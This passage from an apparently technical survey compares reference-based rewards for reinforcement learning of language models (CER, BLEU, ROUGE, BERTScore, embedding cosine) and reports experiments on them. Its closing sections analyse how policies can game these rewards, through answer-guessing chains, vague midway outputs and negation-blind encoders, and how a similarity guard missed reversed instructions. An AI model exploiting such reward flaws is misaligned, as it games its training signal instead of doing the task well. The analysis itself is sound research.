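$$R(a) = \frac{\sum_{j}\pi_\theta(a\mid x,z_j)\,\pi_\theta(y^\star\mid x,z_j)}{\sum_{j}\pi_\theta(a\mid x,z_j)},$$

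where $z_1,z_2,\dots$ are the chains already sampled for the prompt. This is an average of the reference's probability over the chains, weighted by how likely each chain makes $a$.

Take the question of whether quantum physics is deterministic, with the reference answer "No", and imagine three chains:

| Answer | After chain 1 | After chain 2 | After chain 3 | CER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" (reference) | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.53 |
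| "It is not deterministic" | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.54 |
| "Yes" | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.06 |

The paraphrase scores as well as the reference because the same reasoning leads to both. In a real training example with this question, the policy's 16 answers had ten different wordings, and all of them received a positive reward. Averaged over all the answers the policy might give, CER equals the exact-match success rate, as VeriFree does, but it distributes the credit differently.

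However, CER can reward a wrong answer that shares a chain with the reference. In an example from Xiao and colleagues, the correct answer to a counting problem is 14, and the policy's answers of 14, 13 and 94 received rewards of 0.75, 0.31 and 0.00004. They attribute 13's score to its being numerically close to 14. A likelier reason is that the same sort of chain produces both answers, with an off-by-one error at the end when the answer is 13. CER also helps little with long answers. The reference's probability is still close to zero, and if a long answer is likely only after its own chain, that chain gets all the weight and CER becomes VeriFree.

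Xiao and colleagues compared CER with other rewards by training Qwen3-4B-Base on 50,000 university-level questions outside mathematics and averaging scores on six benchmarks. CER reached 48.7%, against 47.7% for a trained verifier model, 47.6% for a rule-based checker, 46.5% for exact match and 44.9% for VeriFree. Training on the average of CER and the rule-based reward gave 49.0%. Using 16 chains per score, CER training took 67 hours, compared with 55 hours for the rule-based checker. CER and the rule-based checker tied after training on mathematics, where rule-based checking works reliably for equivalent answers.

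VeriFree's last place is puzzling, since in theory it has the same expected gradient as exact match with less noise. It also did poorly in Yu and colleagues' tests, scoring 49.4% over seven benchmarks, against 53.6% for their own method and 52.6% for a rule-based reward. Both comparisons were run by developers of competing methods, and Xiao and colleagues do not say whether they limited answers to seven tokens, as the original paper did. Still, neither comparison reproduced VeriFree's original success against a verifier.

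### Reasoning that only delivers the answer

The reward depends on how probable the reference answer becomes, and a chain can make it probable without deriving anything. The policy does not see the reference while it reasons, so it cannot copy the answer, but it can guess. When the guess is right, a chain that just states "the answer is 33" gets the same reward as a full derivation. An exact-match checker also fails to distinguish the two. On hard problems with many possible answers, guesses are rarely right, so derivations get more reward on average. On yes/no questions, a bare guess is right half the time. In next-token prediction, a thought that names the next word gets the highest reward.

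The SFT term can also make the reasoning irrelevant. It makes the reference answer more probable after whatever chain the policy wrote, and after several passes over the data the answer can become probable after any chain. Tang and colleagues saw this kind of overfitting on MATH when they gave the term a large weight, and they attribute it to the policy memorizing the answer regardless of the reasoning. Once an answer is memorized, the rewards for its prompt are high and nearly equal, so they no longer show which chain was better. Yu and colleagues drop prompts whose rewards vary little. They introduced this filter for questions that are too easy or too hard, but it would also remove memorized ones.

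Memorized or leaked answers cannot account for all of the gains, because the models had to produce their own answers to new test questions. Zhou and colleagues and Yu and colleagues also both removed mathematics from the training data and still saw mathematical accuracy rise. The improvement therefore extended beyond the subjects in the training data, although accuracy alone cannot establish that the written reasoning produced the answers.

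## Word overlap and embedding similarity to a reference answer

A similarity reward scores the answer the policy wrote, whereas the methods in the previous section discard that answer and measure how probable the reference answer was. The policy produces a complete output $y$, and a fixed procedure compares it with the reference answer $y^\star$ to compute the reward. Because the policy isn't used to compute the reward, the gradient has no SFT term, and GRPO can use the reward as it would use a verifier's score. Every token of the output normally gets the same credit, so the signal is dense only in the sense that most outputs get different scores.

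### From two texts to a number

BLEU, the standard automatic score in machine translation for many years, counts n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive words. Let $p_n$ be the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. Each n-gram in the reference can match only once, so repeating a good word earns nothing. The score is

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP}\cdot\exp\Big(\sum_{n=1}^{4}\tfrac14\log p_n\Big),\qquad \text{BP}=\min\big(1,\,e^{1-r/c}\big),$$

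where $c$ is the length of the output and $r$ that of the reference. The brevity penalty BP is there because a very short output could otherwise score well by containing only safe words. If any $p_n$ is zero, the whole score is zero, which happens often with single sentences, so implementations usually add a small smoothing term. With several references, an n-gram counts if it occurs in any of them.

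BLEU divides by the length of the output and so measures precision. ROUGE, which comes from research on summarization, divides by the length of the reference and measures recall, the share of the reference that the output covers. The ROUGE-L variant uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest list of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily without gaps:

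$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{\text{LCS}(y,y^\star)}{|y^\star|}.$$

Both scores treat synonyms as different words. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, replaced exact matches with similarities between token embeddings. An encoder, a network that turns text into vectors, reads each text and gives every token a vector that depends on the surrounding words. Each reference token $y^\star_i$ is then paired with whichever output token $y_j$ has the most similar vector, and the other way round:

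$$R=\frac{1}{|y^\star|}\sum_i\max_j \cos(y^\star_i,y_j),\qquad P=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_j\max_i \cos(y^\star_i,y_j),\qquad F=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

The coarsest method uses one embedding for each whole text. With $E(y)$ for the embedding of $y$, the score is the cosine similarity

$$\cos\big(E(y),E(y^\star)\big)=\frac{E(y)\cdot E(y^\star)}{\|E(y)\|\,\|E(y^\star)\|}.$$

An example from the BERTScore paper shows why someone might prefer embedding similarity to word overlap. The reference is "people like foreign cars". The candidate "consumers prefer imported cars" is a paraphrase but shares only one word with the reference, while "people like visiting places abroad" shares two and means something else.

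| Score | Paraphrase | Near-copy |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, single words and pairs only | 0 | 0.32 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| BERTScore (invented similarities) | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Cosine of whole texts (invented embeddings) | 0.96 | 0.60 |

The near-copy shares two of its five words and one of its four word pairs with the reference, so its BLEU is $\sqrt{0.4\times0.25}=0.32$. The paraphrase shares only "cars". The BERTScore example uses hypothetical similarities. In the paraphrase, the best matches for the four reference words have similarities of 0.75, 0.85, 0.85 and 0.95, which average 0.85 in both directions. In the near-copy, "people" and "like" match well, but the best match for "foreign" is "abroad" at 0.65, and the best match for "cars" is "places" at 0.40. Recall is then 0.70, and precision is 0.64 because "visiting" also lacks a good match. The last row uses hypothetical embeddings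 with only two numbers: (3, 4) for the reference, (4, 3) for the paraphrase and (5, 0) for the near-copy. The cosine with the reference is 24/25 for the paraphrase and 15/25 for the near-copy. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but they can still fail to reflect a single word, such as "not", that reverses the meaning.

### Shaping the score

Raw embedding similarities tend to lie in a narrow band. Two unrelated English sentences can easily have a high BERTScore, so its developers estimate a baseline $b$ from a million random sentence pairs and report $(s-b)/(1-b)$ instead of the raw score $s$. With a baseline of 0.85, raw scores of 0.90 and 0.95 become 0.33 and 0.67. This makes the numbers easier to read but does not change any ranking. It also has no effect on GRPO when similarity is the only reward, because GRPO's normalization removes any shift or scaling applied equally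 to all the scores. When the reward has other parts, rescaling changes how much similarity counts relative to them.

Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Explanations*, subtract something that does not cancel. They average the embeddings of a random sample of texts from their dataset to get $v_{\text{avg}}$, and their reward is

$$R = 4\,\big[\cos(E(y),E(y^\star))-\cos(E(y),v_{\text{avg}})\big].$$

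The second term is there because all explanations of exam questions have similar embeddings. It depends on $y$, so it also penalizes generic text. An explanation with a similarity of 0.80 to the reference and 0.78 to the average earns 0.08, while one with 0.82 and 0.65 earns 0.68. Without the subtraction, the two rewards would differ by only 0.08 instead of 0.60.

A threshold also changes the update. In *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) give no similarity reward when the score $s$ is below a level $\tau$, and $(s-\tau)/(1-\tau)$ when it is above. They set $\tau$ to roughly the model's score before reinforcement learning. If $\tau$ is 0.55, scores of 0.40, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70 become rewards of 0, 0, 0.11 and 0.33. The policy no longer learns from differences between outputs below the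 threshold, which may well be noise. However, a group with no output above the threshold provides no similarity signal, as with a verifier when every answer fails.

Raising the similarity to a power shifts credit toward the best outputs. *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)* (Plashchinsky, 2025) uses $\max(0,\cos)^\alpha$ with $\alpha\ge1$. For four rollouts with similarities of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, GRPO's advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. With $\alpha=4$ they become −1.16, −0.60, +0.26 and +1.50, so the third rollout loses almost half its credit. The exponent has little effect when the similarities are very close together, because any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short range and GRPO's normalization removes the slope.

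Most studies also add simple checks for problems the similarity score doesn't detect. A multilingual encoder may give a high score to a sentence that mixes two languages, so the Tibetan study by Zhang, Liu and colleagues adds a reward for keeping to one script. *RLSR* (Wang, Wong and Belkin, 2025) subtracts 1 if the output repeats a passage longer than both 100 characters and a tenth of the reference, though training was stable without this rule.

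Papers that add several rewards together handle differences in scale in different ways. Pappone and colleagues simply add theirs, and the factor of 4 brings similarity into roughly the same range as their 0-or-1 rewards. *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses BERTScore as one of four rewards and standardizes each reward within the group of rollouts before taking a weighted sum, so differences in scale don't distort the weights. However, standardizing also gives a reward that barely differs between rollouts the same spread as one that separates them clearly.

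### BLEU as a reward for following instructions

Researchers have known for two decades that BLEU is a crude measure of quality, and earlier attempts to train on it were often unstable or produced worse text. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried again with modern models in *BLEUBERI*. Before training, they checked whether BLEU agreed with human preferences. They took about 900 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models, had other language models write reference answers, and counted how often the person had preferred the answer with the higher BLEU score.

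With five references per prompt, BLEU picked the same answer from each pair as people did 74.2% of the time. Two reward models, with 8 and 27 billion parameters, reached 76.7% and 77.6% (the paper's introduction gives 75.6% for the larger one). Always choosing the longer answer gave 65.1%, about nine points below BLEU. BLEU did poorly on math and reasoning, where equivalent expressions can look different. These figures may overstate BLEU's value as a training signal, because the answers in each pair came from different models. GRPO has to rank several answers from one policy, and those are probably harder to tell apart.

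Agreement depended heavily on which model wrote the reference. A single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o gave more than 72% agreement, but one from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters gave 60.9%, worse than the length rule. References from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong model, gave only 69.5%. They were 4.5 times as long as the answers being scored, and Chang and colleagues suspect that the many unmatched n-grams obscured the useful ones.

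For training they used the 5,000 prompts, out of a pool of 50,000, on which the starting model's BLEU was lowest. The references came with the dataset, and people had written nearly half of them. GPT-4.1-mini judged the trained models on four instruction-following benchmarks, with these average scores:

| Starting model | Before | SFT, one pass | SFT, same number of steps | BLEU reward | Reward model |
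|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 40.0 | 45.8 | 44.6 | 45.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 32.2 | 37.7 | 33.8 | 36.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after initial SFT | 29.1 | 33.2 | 32.1 | 32.2 | 31.6 |

Random rewards took the larger Qwen model only to 35.3 and made the smaller one worse, so the gains come from BLEU. The comparison with SFT depends on whether training is matched by passes over the data or by update steps, because GRPO with groups of eight takes many more steps per pass. When SFT ran for the same number of steps, about nine passes, it beat the BLEU reward on both Qwen models without generating any rollouts. The case for BLEU is therefore stronger when the alternative is a reward model, which is slower to run and needs preference data, than when it is SFT on the same references.

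Two of the paper's co-authors compared 120 anonymized pairs of answers from the 7-billion-parameter models. One rated the BLEU-trained model at least as good as the one trained with a reward model in 67.5% of pairs, and the other did so in 52.5%. On two of three sets of factual questions, the BLEU-trained model made better-supported claims than either alternative.

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, tested BLEU independently, as a baseline for their own method. On five instruction-following benchmarks, it raised Qwen2.5-3B from 9.6 to 23.8 and Qwen2.5-7B from 11.6 to 31.6. An SFT run on the same 10,000 prompts did better (26.7 and 36.3), as did a reward model (28.8 and 37.3) and Yu and colleagues' reward from the previous section, the average token probability of the reference (27.5 and 36.7). Jiang and colleagues chose their prompts at random, which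 could explain part of BLEU's weaker results, because Chang and colleagues had found that training with BLEU gains much less from random prompts than from hard ones.

Jiang and colleagues' method still measures word overlap, but it counts only keywords. GPT-4o-mini lists the key points of each reference and picks out keywords for them, which make up about 15% of the text. The content reward measures how much of this keyword sequence appears in the rollout in the right order, and a second reward comes from small programs that check features such as length and formatting. The two models reached 31.1 and 39.8, slightly above SFT on ten times as much data. This suggests that BLEU leaves much of the information in a reference unused. However, the keywords also add information from another language model, which decides which parts of the answer are important.

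Overlap is less controversial when answers are short. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026), a model with under a billion parameters learned to answer questions by searching. One reward required an exact match with the listed answer. Another was token F1, which combines precision and recall over single words, so "Obama" scores 0.67 when the reference is "Barack Obama". Training with F1 worked better with all three random seeds, even when the test counted only exact matches. Partial credit gave the small model something to learn from before it could produce whole answers.

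### Embedding rewards for open-ended writing

Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, found that embedding scores can make a model worse, even though they recognize paraphrases that word overlap misses. They trained the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on about 30,000 prompts drawn from a Reddit forum for simple explanations (ELI5), general instructions (Alpaca), and prompts built backward from existing documents (LongForm). GPT-4 rated the trained models' answers from 1 to 5. For the larger model, four of the researchers also rated answers to 150 prompts.

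| Training | 1.5B, GPT-4 | 3B, GPT-4 | 3B, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.21 | 3.59 | 3.21 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 2.62 | 3.37 | 3.31 |
| BERTScore reward | 2.47 | 3.49 | 3.23 |
| PrefBERT reward | 3.74 | 3.98 | 3.36 |
| General reward model | 3.79 | 3.99 | 2.55 |
| SFT | 2.57 | 2.59 | 1.93 |

PrefBERT, a small network with 150 million parameters, takes the reference and the output together and predicts a quality rating. Like BERTScore, it uses a reference, but Li and colleagues trained it on 19,000 rated answers, which makes it a learned reward model. With the same prompts, references and starting models, training with PrefBERT helped and training with BERTScore did not, so the choice of score accounts for the difference within this study.

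The harm to the larger model is less certain. Human raters scored the BERTScore-trained version as highly as the original. They also disagreed sharply with GPT-4 about the version trained with the general reward model, whose answers averaged 710 words, so small differences in GPT-4's ratings are unreliable. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's drop of 0.74 is much too large to dismiss for that reason, but nobody collected human ratings for that model.

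Li and colleagues point out that the rewards barely changed during training, by 0.05 for ROUGE-L and 0.25 for BERTScore, and suggest that the signal was too weak. That explanation fits ROUGE-L, but a rise of 0.25 is large for BERTScore, which usually stays within a narrow range. The policy may instead have learned to raise its BERTScore without writing better answers.

Wang, Wong and Belkin had better results with plain cosine similarity. They trained base models, which have had no instruction tuning, on 100,000 examples from each of two instruction datasets. On AlpacaEval, where a language model compares answers, Qwen2.5-7B won 26.3% of comparisons after training with the cosine reward on one of the datasets and 21.0% after SFT on the same examples. SFT followed by the cosine reward gave 30.7%.

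In their other tests, the better method depended on the skill. After training on the other dataset, SFT improved the same model's score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from 56.7% to 65.2%. The cosine reward left the score unchanged with a small encoder and raised it to 62.8% with a large one. On MMLU-Pro, the broad knowledge test, SFT cut the Llama model's accuracy from 33.0% to 23.1%, while the cosine reward preserved it. This difference may not come from the reward, because the SFT runs used a learning rate 10 to 30 times higher, which by itself could cause more forgetting.

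### Translation, headlines and exam explanations

The Tibetan study used Qwen3-4B, which has little ability in Tibetan. SFT on a narrow set of Tibetan texts can damage the model's existing abilities. Zhang, Liu and colleagues first fine-tuned it briefly with SFT on 5,000 examples so that it could write in the right script. They then ran GRPO with eight rollouts per prompt, on about 90,000 examples for Tibetan–Chinese translation and 15,000 for Tibetan headlines. The encoder was a model for China's minority languages that they had trained further on pairs of Chinese and Tibetan sentences. They compared the resulting model with one trained by SFT on all the same data. GPT-5.2 judged pairs of outputs, and a Chinese reading test, CMRC, measured how much general ability remained.

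| | Translation, SFT | Translation, embedding reward | Headlines, SFT | Headlines, embedding reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap (BLEU-4 or ROUGE-L) | 0.601 | 0.452 | 0.310 | 0.253 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.828 | 0.716 | 0.650 | 0.640 |
| Preferred by the judge | 59.2% | 33.5% | 35.1% | 51.2% |
| Chinese reading test | 41.8 | 47.0 | 44.2 | 45.1 |

SFT clearly beat reinforcement learning on translation. It even scored higher on embedding similarity than the policy trained on that reward, so reinforcement learning fell far short of the best available score. On headlines, the judge preferred the policy trained with the embedding reward, despite its lower overlap with the references. A sentence to translate has a fixed meaning, but an article can have many good headlines, and the one in the dataset is not necessarily the best.

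The embedding reward also preserved more of the model's Chinese ability than SFT did, by five points after translation training and about one point after headline training. Zhang, Liu and colleagues attribute this to aligning meaning instead of wording. Again, a simpler explanation may be that SFT changed the model more, since it ran for three passes at 40 times the learning rate of the reinforcement learning, which ran for one. A model that changes less usually forgets less, but it also learns less, as the translation scores suggest. Separating the two explanations would require comparing the methods at equal Tibetan ability, or running SFT with a lower learning rate or fewer passes.

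On translation, with other conditions equal, the embedding reward with the script check reached a similarity of 0.716, BLEU with the script check reached 0.638, and all three together reached 0.618. These scores are weak evidence of which translations were better, because the evaluation used the same kind of similarity that the first reward optimizes. The importance of the script check is clearer. Removing it from the three-part reward lowered similarity to 0.231, and the model often mixed Tibetan with Chinese.

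Pappone and colleagues trained a model to explain the answers to questions from Italy's medical-school entrance exam. They further pretrained it on textbooks, ran SFT on tutors' explanations, and then ran 1,000 steps of GRPO. The reward combined similarity to the tutor's explanation with points for the correct answer, for placing the explanation and the answer inside Italian-language tags, and for including some reasoning. Three language models then compared explanations from different versions of the model, and these comparisons were used to compute Elo ratings. The version trained with embedding similarity scored 1554, the one trained with ROUGE scored 1507, and one trained with a language model's verdicts as the reward scored 1481, compared with 1467 for the starting model.

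A lead of 47 points over ROUGE corresponds to winning about 57% of comparisons, a modest advantage. In a separate comparison, all three rewards produced the same accuracy, 58%, presumably because all three versions were also rewarded for correct answers. Similarity improved only the quality of the explanations, as judged by three fairly small models. This is probably the safest use of a similarity reward, since the answer check rules out the worst failure, an explanation that resembles the reference but reaches the wrong answer.

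PGSRM offers the weakest evidence of the group. Plashchinsky used GPT-4o-mini to write reference outputs for five simple tasks, such as naming antonyms, mixing colors and copying a sentence, and rewarded GPT-2 models for the cosine similarity between their outputs and these references. The models learned almost nothing in 100,000 attempts when the reward was 1 for correct outputs and 0 for all others. The similarity reward rose on every task, so it was dense enough to train on, but the paper reports the training reward, not how many outputs were correct. On the copying task, the reward settled between 0.6 and 0.8, although a perfect copy would earn 1.

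### Why the results conflict

Li and colleagues found that using BERTScore as the reward lowered quality, but in a smaller experiment, Chang and colleagues found that it worked as well as BLEU. Chang's group trained Qwen2.5-7B on the 1,000 hardest prompts, with five references each, and both rewards raised the model's average score by ten points, to 44.2. BERTScore alone therefore cannot explain the drop in quality that Li and colleagues found.

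The most obvious difference is the starting model. On general instruction-following benchmarks, most of the large gains from BLEU or cosine similarity came from base models, which often fail to answer the question at all and so can learn something from almost any decent reference. In the main experiment by Chang and colleagues, the BLEU-trained 7-billion-parameter model still finished at 44.6, below the 51.2 of Qwen's own instruction-tuned version. Li and colleagues started from models that were already instruction-tuned. Jiang and colleagues tested their keyword reward on both kinds of model, and the results partly support this explanation. The reward raised the tuned models from 29.3 to 36.4 and from 41.0 to 46.4, gains of 5 to 7 points, while the base models gained more than 20. For BLEU and cosine similarity, the nearest experiments added a round of SFT before the reinforcement learning,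 with conflicting results. The SFT made BLEU training less effective for Chang and colleagues' Qwen models but helped the cosine reward in the AlpacaEval results of Wang, Wong and Belkin. A tuned model can also have a lot left to learn about a particular task. The Tibetan study started from one, and after the short SFT course the embedding reward still raised the similarity of its translations from 0.56 to 0.72.

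Chang and colleagues tested reference quality more directly by changing only the source of the references for 1,000 hard prompts. Training with the dataset's own references gave a score of 45.3, compared with 42.9 for references from o4-mini, 42.4 for Claude and 41.9 for a small Llama model. Gemini's references gave 34.6, almost no improvement. Length is again the likely cause, since Gemini's references averaged 670 tokens and training cut the policy's responses off at 512. Adding more references did not help here, although it had improved agreement with people. Across the five models that wrote references, agreement was only weakly correlated with training success (0.34).

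These two explanations may be the same. A similarity reward is highest for a copy of the reference, so it can improve the policy only where the reference is better than what the policy already writes. Chang and colleagues' experiment with difficulty fits this. Training on the 1,000 prompts where the model was already closest to the reference gave 33.4, slightly below the starting score, compared with 40.7 for random prompts and 45.3 for the hardest. Li and colleagues' results by dataset also fit, with one exception. Many ELI5 references are casual Reddit posts, and some are wrong. The small model lost most on ELI5 under BERTScore, falling from 3.61 to 2.34, and SFT on the references also did the most damage there. The exception is the 3-billion-parameter model, which lost about 0.1 on each of the three datasets.

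There is less evidence about the encoder. Wang, Wong and Belkin compared a 33-million-parameter encoder, which processes only the first 512 tokens, with an 8-billion-parameter encoder that processes the whole text. On one training dataset, all three models scored two to six points higher on programming with the large encoder. On the other, the Llama model did marginally better with the small one. The developers of the Tibetan encoder trained it specially for its languages and checked on a small set of sentence pairs that its scores tracked degrees of similarity, but they did not train a policy with an ordinary encoder for comparison.

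BLEU and cosine similarity both improved base models on broad instruction data, and in the Tibetan study the similarity reward compared better with SFT on headlines, the more open-ended of the two tasks. These results give little support to the idea that similarity works better on narrow tasks, where good answers resemble each other, than on a broad mixture of prompts. Nobody has varied the breadth of the task while holding the model and the quality of the references fixed.

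## How similarity rewards are gamed, noisy or uninformative

A similarity reward helps GRPO only if it ranks the better rollouts for a prompt above the worse ones. The ranking can be poor from the start because an encoder may give nearly the same embedding to a sentence and its opposite, or nearly the same score to every rollout. It can also get worse during training if the policy learns to write text that scores well for reasons unrelated to quality.

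### Opposite meanings with similar embeddings

Li, Michail and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence Smith*, measured how often an encoder confuses a sentence with one that means something else. Their program turns a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, changes one thing in the graph, and turns the result back into a sentence. From a sentence saying that you need to get somebody like Warren, it makes one saying that you don't. The encoder fails if it places the altered sentence at least as close to the original as a true paraphrase, such as advice to find someone similar to Warren. These are the failure rates over 29 encoders:

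| Change to the sentence | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Replacing a word with its opposite | 31.0% |
| Adding a negation | 29.2% |
| Swapping roles ("the tiger bites the snake" for "the snake bites the tiger") | 20.8% |
| Removing a detail | 10.3% |
| Replacing a word with a more general one | 8.7% |

Two annotators checked 200 of the altered sentences and agreed that nearly all had changed in meaning. The encoders were right more often than not, but their accuracy depended heavily on wording. Some of the paraphrases shared most of their words with the original, while others, written by ChatGPT, shared far fewer. All 29 encoders did worse on the ChatGPT paraphrases. LaBSE, a multilingual encoder, fell from 0.97 to 0.54 on a combined score where 1 is perfect.

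Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, took sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 1 and compared the embedding of each first sentence with those of its partner and its own negation. The negation was closer than the partner in 52% of cases when the partner was rated between 0.6 and 0.8, and in about 23% when it was rated above 0.8. With one encoder, the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with its negation and 0.88 with another headline that said almost the same thing.

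*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, August 2026) audited a guard in a production system that should raise an alarm when a rewritten instruction no longer means the same as the original. The guard raises the alarm when the cosine similarity between the two falls below 0.60. It caught none of 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, including one that turned "withhold the study drug" into "administer the study drug" and scored 0.96.

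The threshold was part of the problem, since the lowest score among the 56 was 0.83 and the guard also passed all 15 faithful rewrites. But a different threshold would hardly have helped. Even the best one, chosen using the test data, reached a balanced accuracy below 0.58, where 0.5 is chance. The guard's encoder did worst on changed quantities and on weakened obligations, such as "should" in place of "must". On negation it was only slightly worse than chance.

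In 180 comparisons across nine encoder set-ups, reversing an instruction always moved its embedding less than faithfully restating it did. This doesn't show that embeddings cannot represent negation, because people reverse an instruction by changing a word or two but restate it by replacing almost everything. The reversals shared about 72% of their words with the original, and the restatements about 6%.

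To separate meaning from wording, the audit also compared four rewrites of each of 20 instructions. Two kept the meaning and two reversed it, and in each pair one shared many words with the original and the other few. When a restatement and a reversal had about the same word overlap with the original, the reversal moved the embedding further in 29 of 36 comparisons. The AUC for telling same from opposite meaning ranged from 0.44 to 0.82 with overlap matched, depending on the encoder. Without matching, it was exactly 0 in 13 of 18 tests, meaning that every reversal scored above every restatement. The two best encoders reached AUCs of 0.79 to 0.90 at telling complete reversals from paraphrases when both shared many words with the original.

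There are only ten pairs in each category, one annotator labeled them, and a single language model generated the short instructions. Still, the drop in *Sentence Smith* when paraphrases shared fewer words supports the same conclusion with far more data.

The unmatched comparison is more relevant to training, because nobody can match rollouts for word overlap while a policy is learning. The matched comparison measures what an encoder can represent. If one rollout copies the reference but puts a "not" in the wrong place, and another gives the right answer in different words, the copy will often get the higher reward, even from a fairly good encoder.

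One obvious remedy is a better encoder. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an encoder on 248,000 triples, each containing a sentence, a hedged version and a negated version. Training moved the sentence's embedding closer to that of the hedged version and further from that of the negated one. Before fine-tuning, "Global warming is real" had a cosine similarity of 0.81 with "Global warming is a hoax" and 0.78 with a sentence saying there was no doubt about it. Afterward, the similarity with the "hoax" sentence was 0.39 and the similarity with the "no doubt" sentence was 0.85. The average score on four negation benchmarks rose from 32 to 54, but the score for document retrieval fell from 43 to 36.

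This encoder might create a new problem if used as a reward. It was trained to treat "I will probably go to school" as close to "I will go to school", so a policy could hedge everything and lose little reward. Cao leaves the encoder unchanged and gives more weight to the embedding dimensions that best separate paraphrases from negations in a set of examples. Both papers tested their methods on benchmarks, not as rewards.

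Frias tried three repairs on the production guard's task, and none of them worked on examples from a separate authoring session. Switching to the encoder that did best in the audit gave a balanced accuracy of 0.43. A formula that combined cosine similarity with word overlap scored 0.75 on one set of examples and 0.53 on the other, because wording related to meaning differently in the two sets. The AUC of a network trained to judge entailment (whether one text follows from, contradicts or is neutral to another) fell from 0.83 to 0.53.

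Entailment models may need training on the relevant subject. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a model fine-tuned for the task reached 89.8% accuracy on a medical entailment test, compared with 59.9% for GPT-4. But fine-tuning requires someone to produce training examples, and much of the appeal of a similarity reward was that it avoided that kind of work.

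### Differences too small to mean anything

Encoders' cosines also tend to cover only part of the scale. Cao found that the E5 family of encoders gave cosines between 0.6 and 1 to pairs that people had rated below 0.2. The cosines of four rollouts that all address the question will span an even narrower range. If they are 0.90, 0.91, 0.92 and 0.93, GRPO turns them into advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, the same as it would for cosines of 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90.

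Whether this does any harm depends on where the differences come from. Suppose that real differences in quality give the scores within a group a standard deviation of $\sigma_q$, and that irrelevant features of the wording independently add $\sigma_n$. The correlation between an output's advantage and its quality is then

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_q}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_n^2}}.$$

With standard deviations of $\sigma_q=0.005$ for quality and $\sigma_n=0.01$ for noise, the correlation between score and quality is 0.45, and only a fifth of the variance in the advantages comes from quality. The update is still as large as it would be with a noise-free score.

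Random errors in the reward would largely cancel over many prompts and only slow training down, but errors that correlate with a trait of the text push the policy in the same direction on every prompt. If the encoder gives slightly higher scores to longer answers, or to answers that reuse the reference's words, the policy will learn to produce such answers.

Without the division by the standard deviation, the update is proportional to the spread of the scores, so the group with cosines from 0.60 to 0.90 would count ten times as much as the one from 0.90 to 0.93. Dropping groups whose scores barely differ has a similar effect. Neither change improves the ranking within a group, and a wide spread may only mean that one rollout was off topic.

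Training on a similarity score that contains too little information may improve neither the score nor the output. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) trained a model to reconstruct texts from a language model's internal activations. For each text, the researchers sampled several reconstructions and used direct preference optimization (DPO) to raise the probability of the one with the highest BERTScore relative to the one with the lowest. After one round on about 18,000 pairs, BERTScore had hardly changed, and the reconstructions preserved slightly less of the original texts' gist and detail.

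Training on a language model's ratings of either gist or detail improved both qualities, although BERTScore fell. The comparison somewhat favors the ratings, because the evaluation measured the same two qualities. That bias does not explain why training directly on BERTScore failed to improve even BERTScore.

Li, Chang and colleagues' small model got worse with a BERTScore reward. They cite several earlier studies in which word-overlap and embedding scores correlated poorly with human preferences on long answers. The 74% agreement that Chang and colleagues found for BLEU is better than those studies would suggest, but it comes from pairs of answers by different models.

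### Why a vague answer can score best

A similarity reward can favor the wrong answer even if the encoder is perfect. Suppose a prompt has two equally good answers whose embeddings have a cosine of 0, and each is the reference in half of the dataset's examples for that prompt. The policy has no information about which one its output will be compared with. Either answer gets a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, an average of 0.5. An output whose embedding lies midway between the two has a cosine of 0.71 with both, so it gets 0.71 every time.

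GRPO would train on this difference. In a group with one rollout of each kind, the midway output gets an advantage of +0.33 whichever reference the dataset contains. Each committed answer gets +1.03 when it matches the reference and −1.36 when it does not, for an average of −0.16.

The same holds for any number of acceptable answers. Scale all embeddings to length 1, and let $\mu$ be the average embedding of the references that might go with a prompt. An output with embedding $u$ has an expected reward of

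$$\mathbb{E}[\cos(u,e)] = u\cdot\mu.$$

The reward is largest when $u$ points in the same direction as $\mu$, and it then equals $\|\mu\|$, the length of $\mu$. A randomly chosen reference answer earns $\|\mu\|^2$ on average, which is smaller unless all the references have the same embedding. With ten references whose embeddings are at right angles to each other, the largest possible reward is 0.32, but each reference answer earns only 0.10.

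A policy can exploit this only if some text has an embedding near the center. A likely candidate is a general statement that covers every topic without making a specific claim about any of them. Some texts also lie close to very many others in an embedding space, which is called hubness, and an output near such a text could score fairly well against many references.

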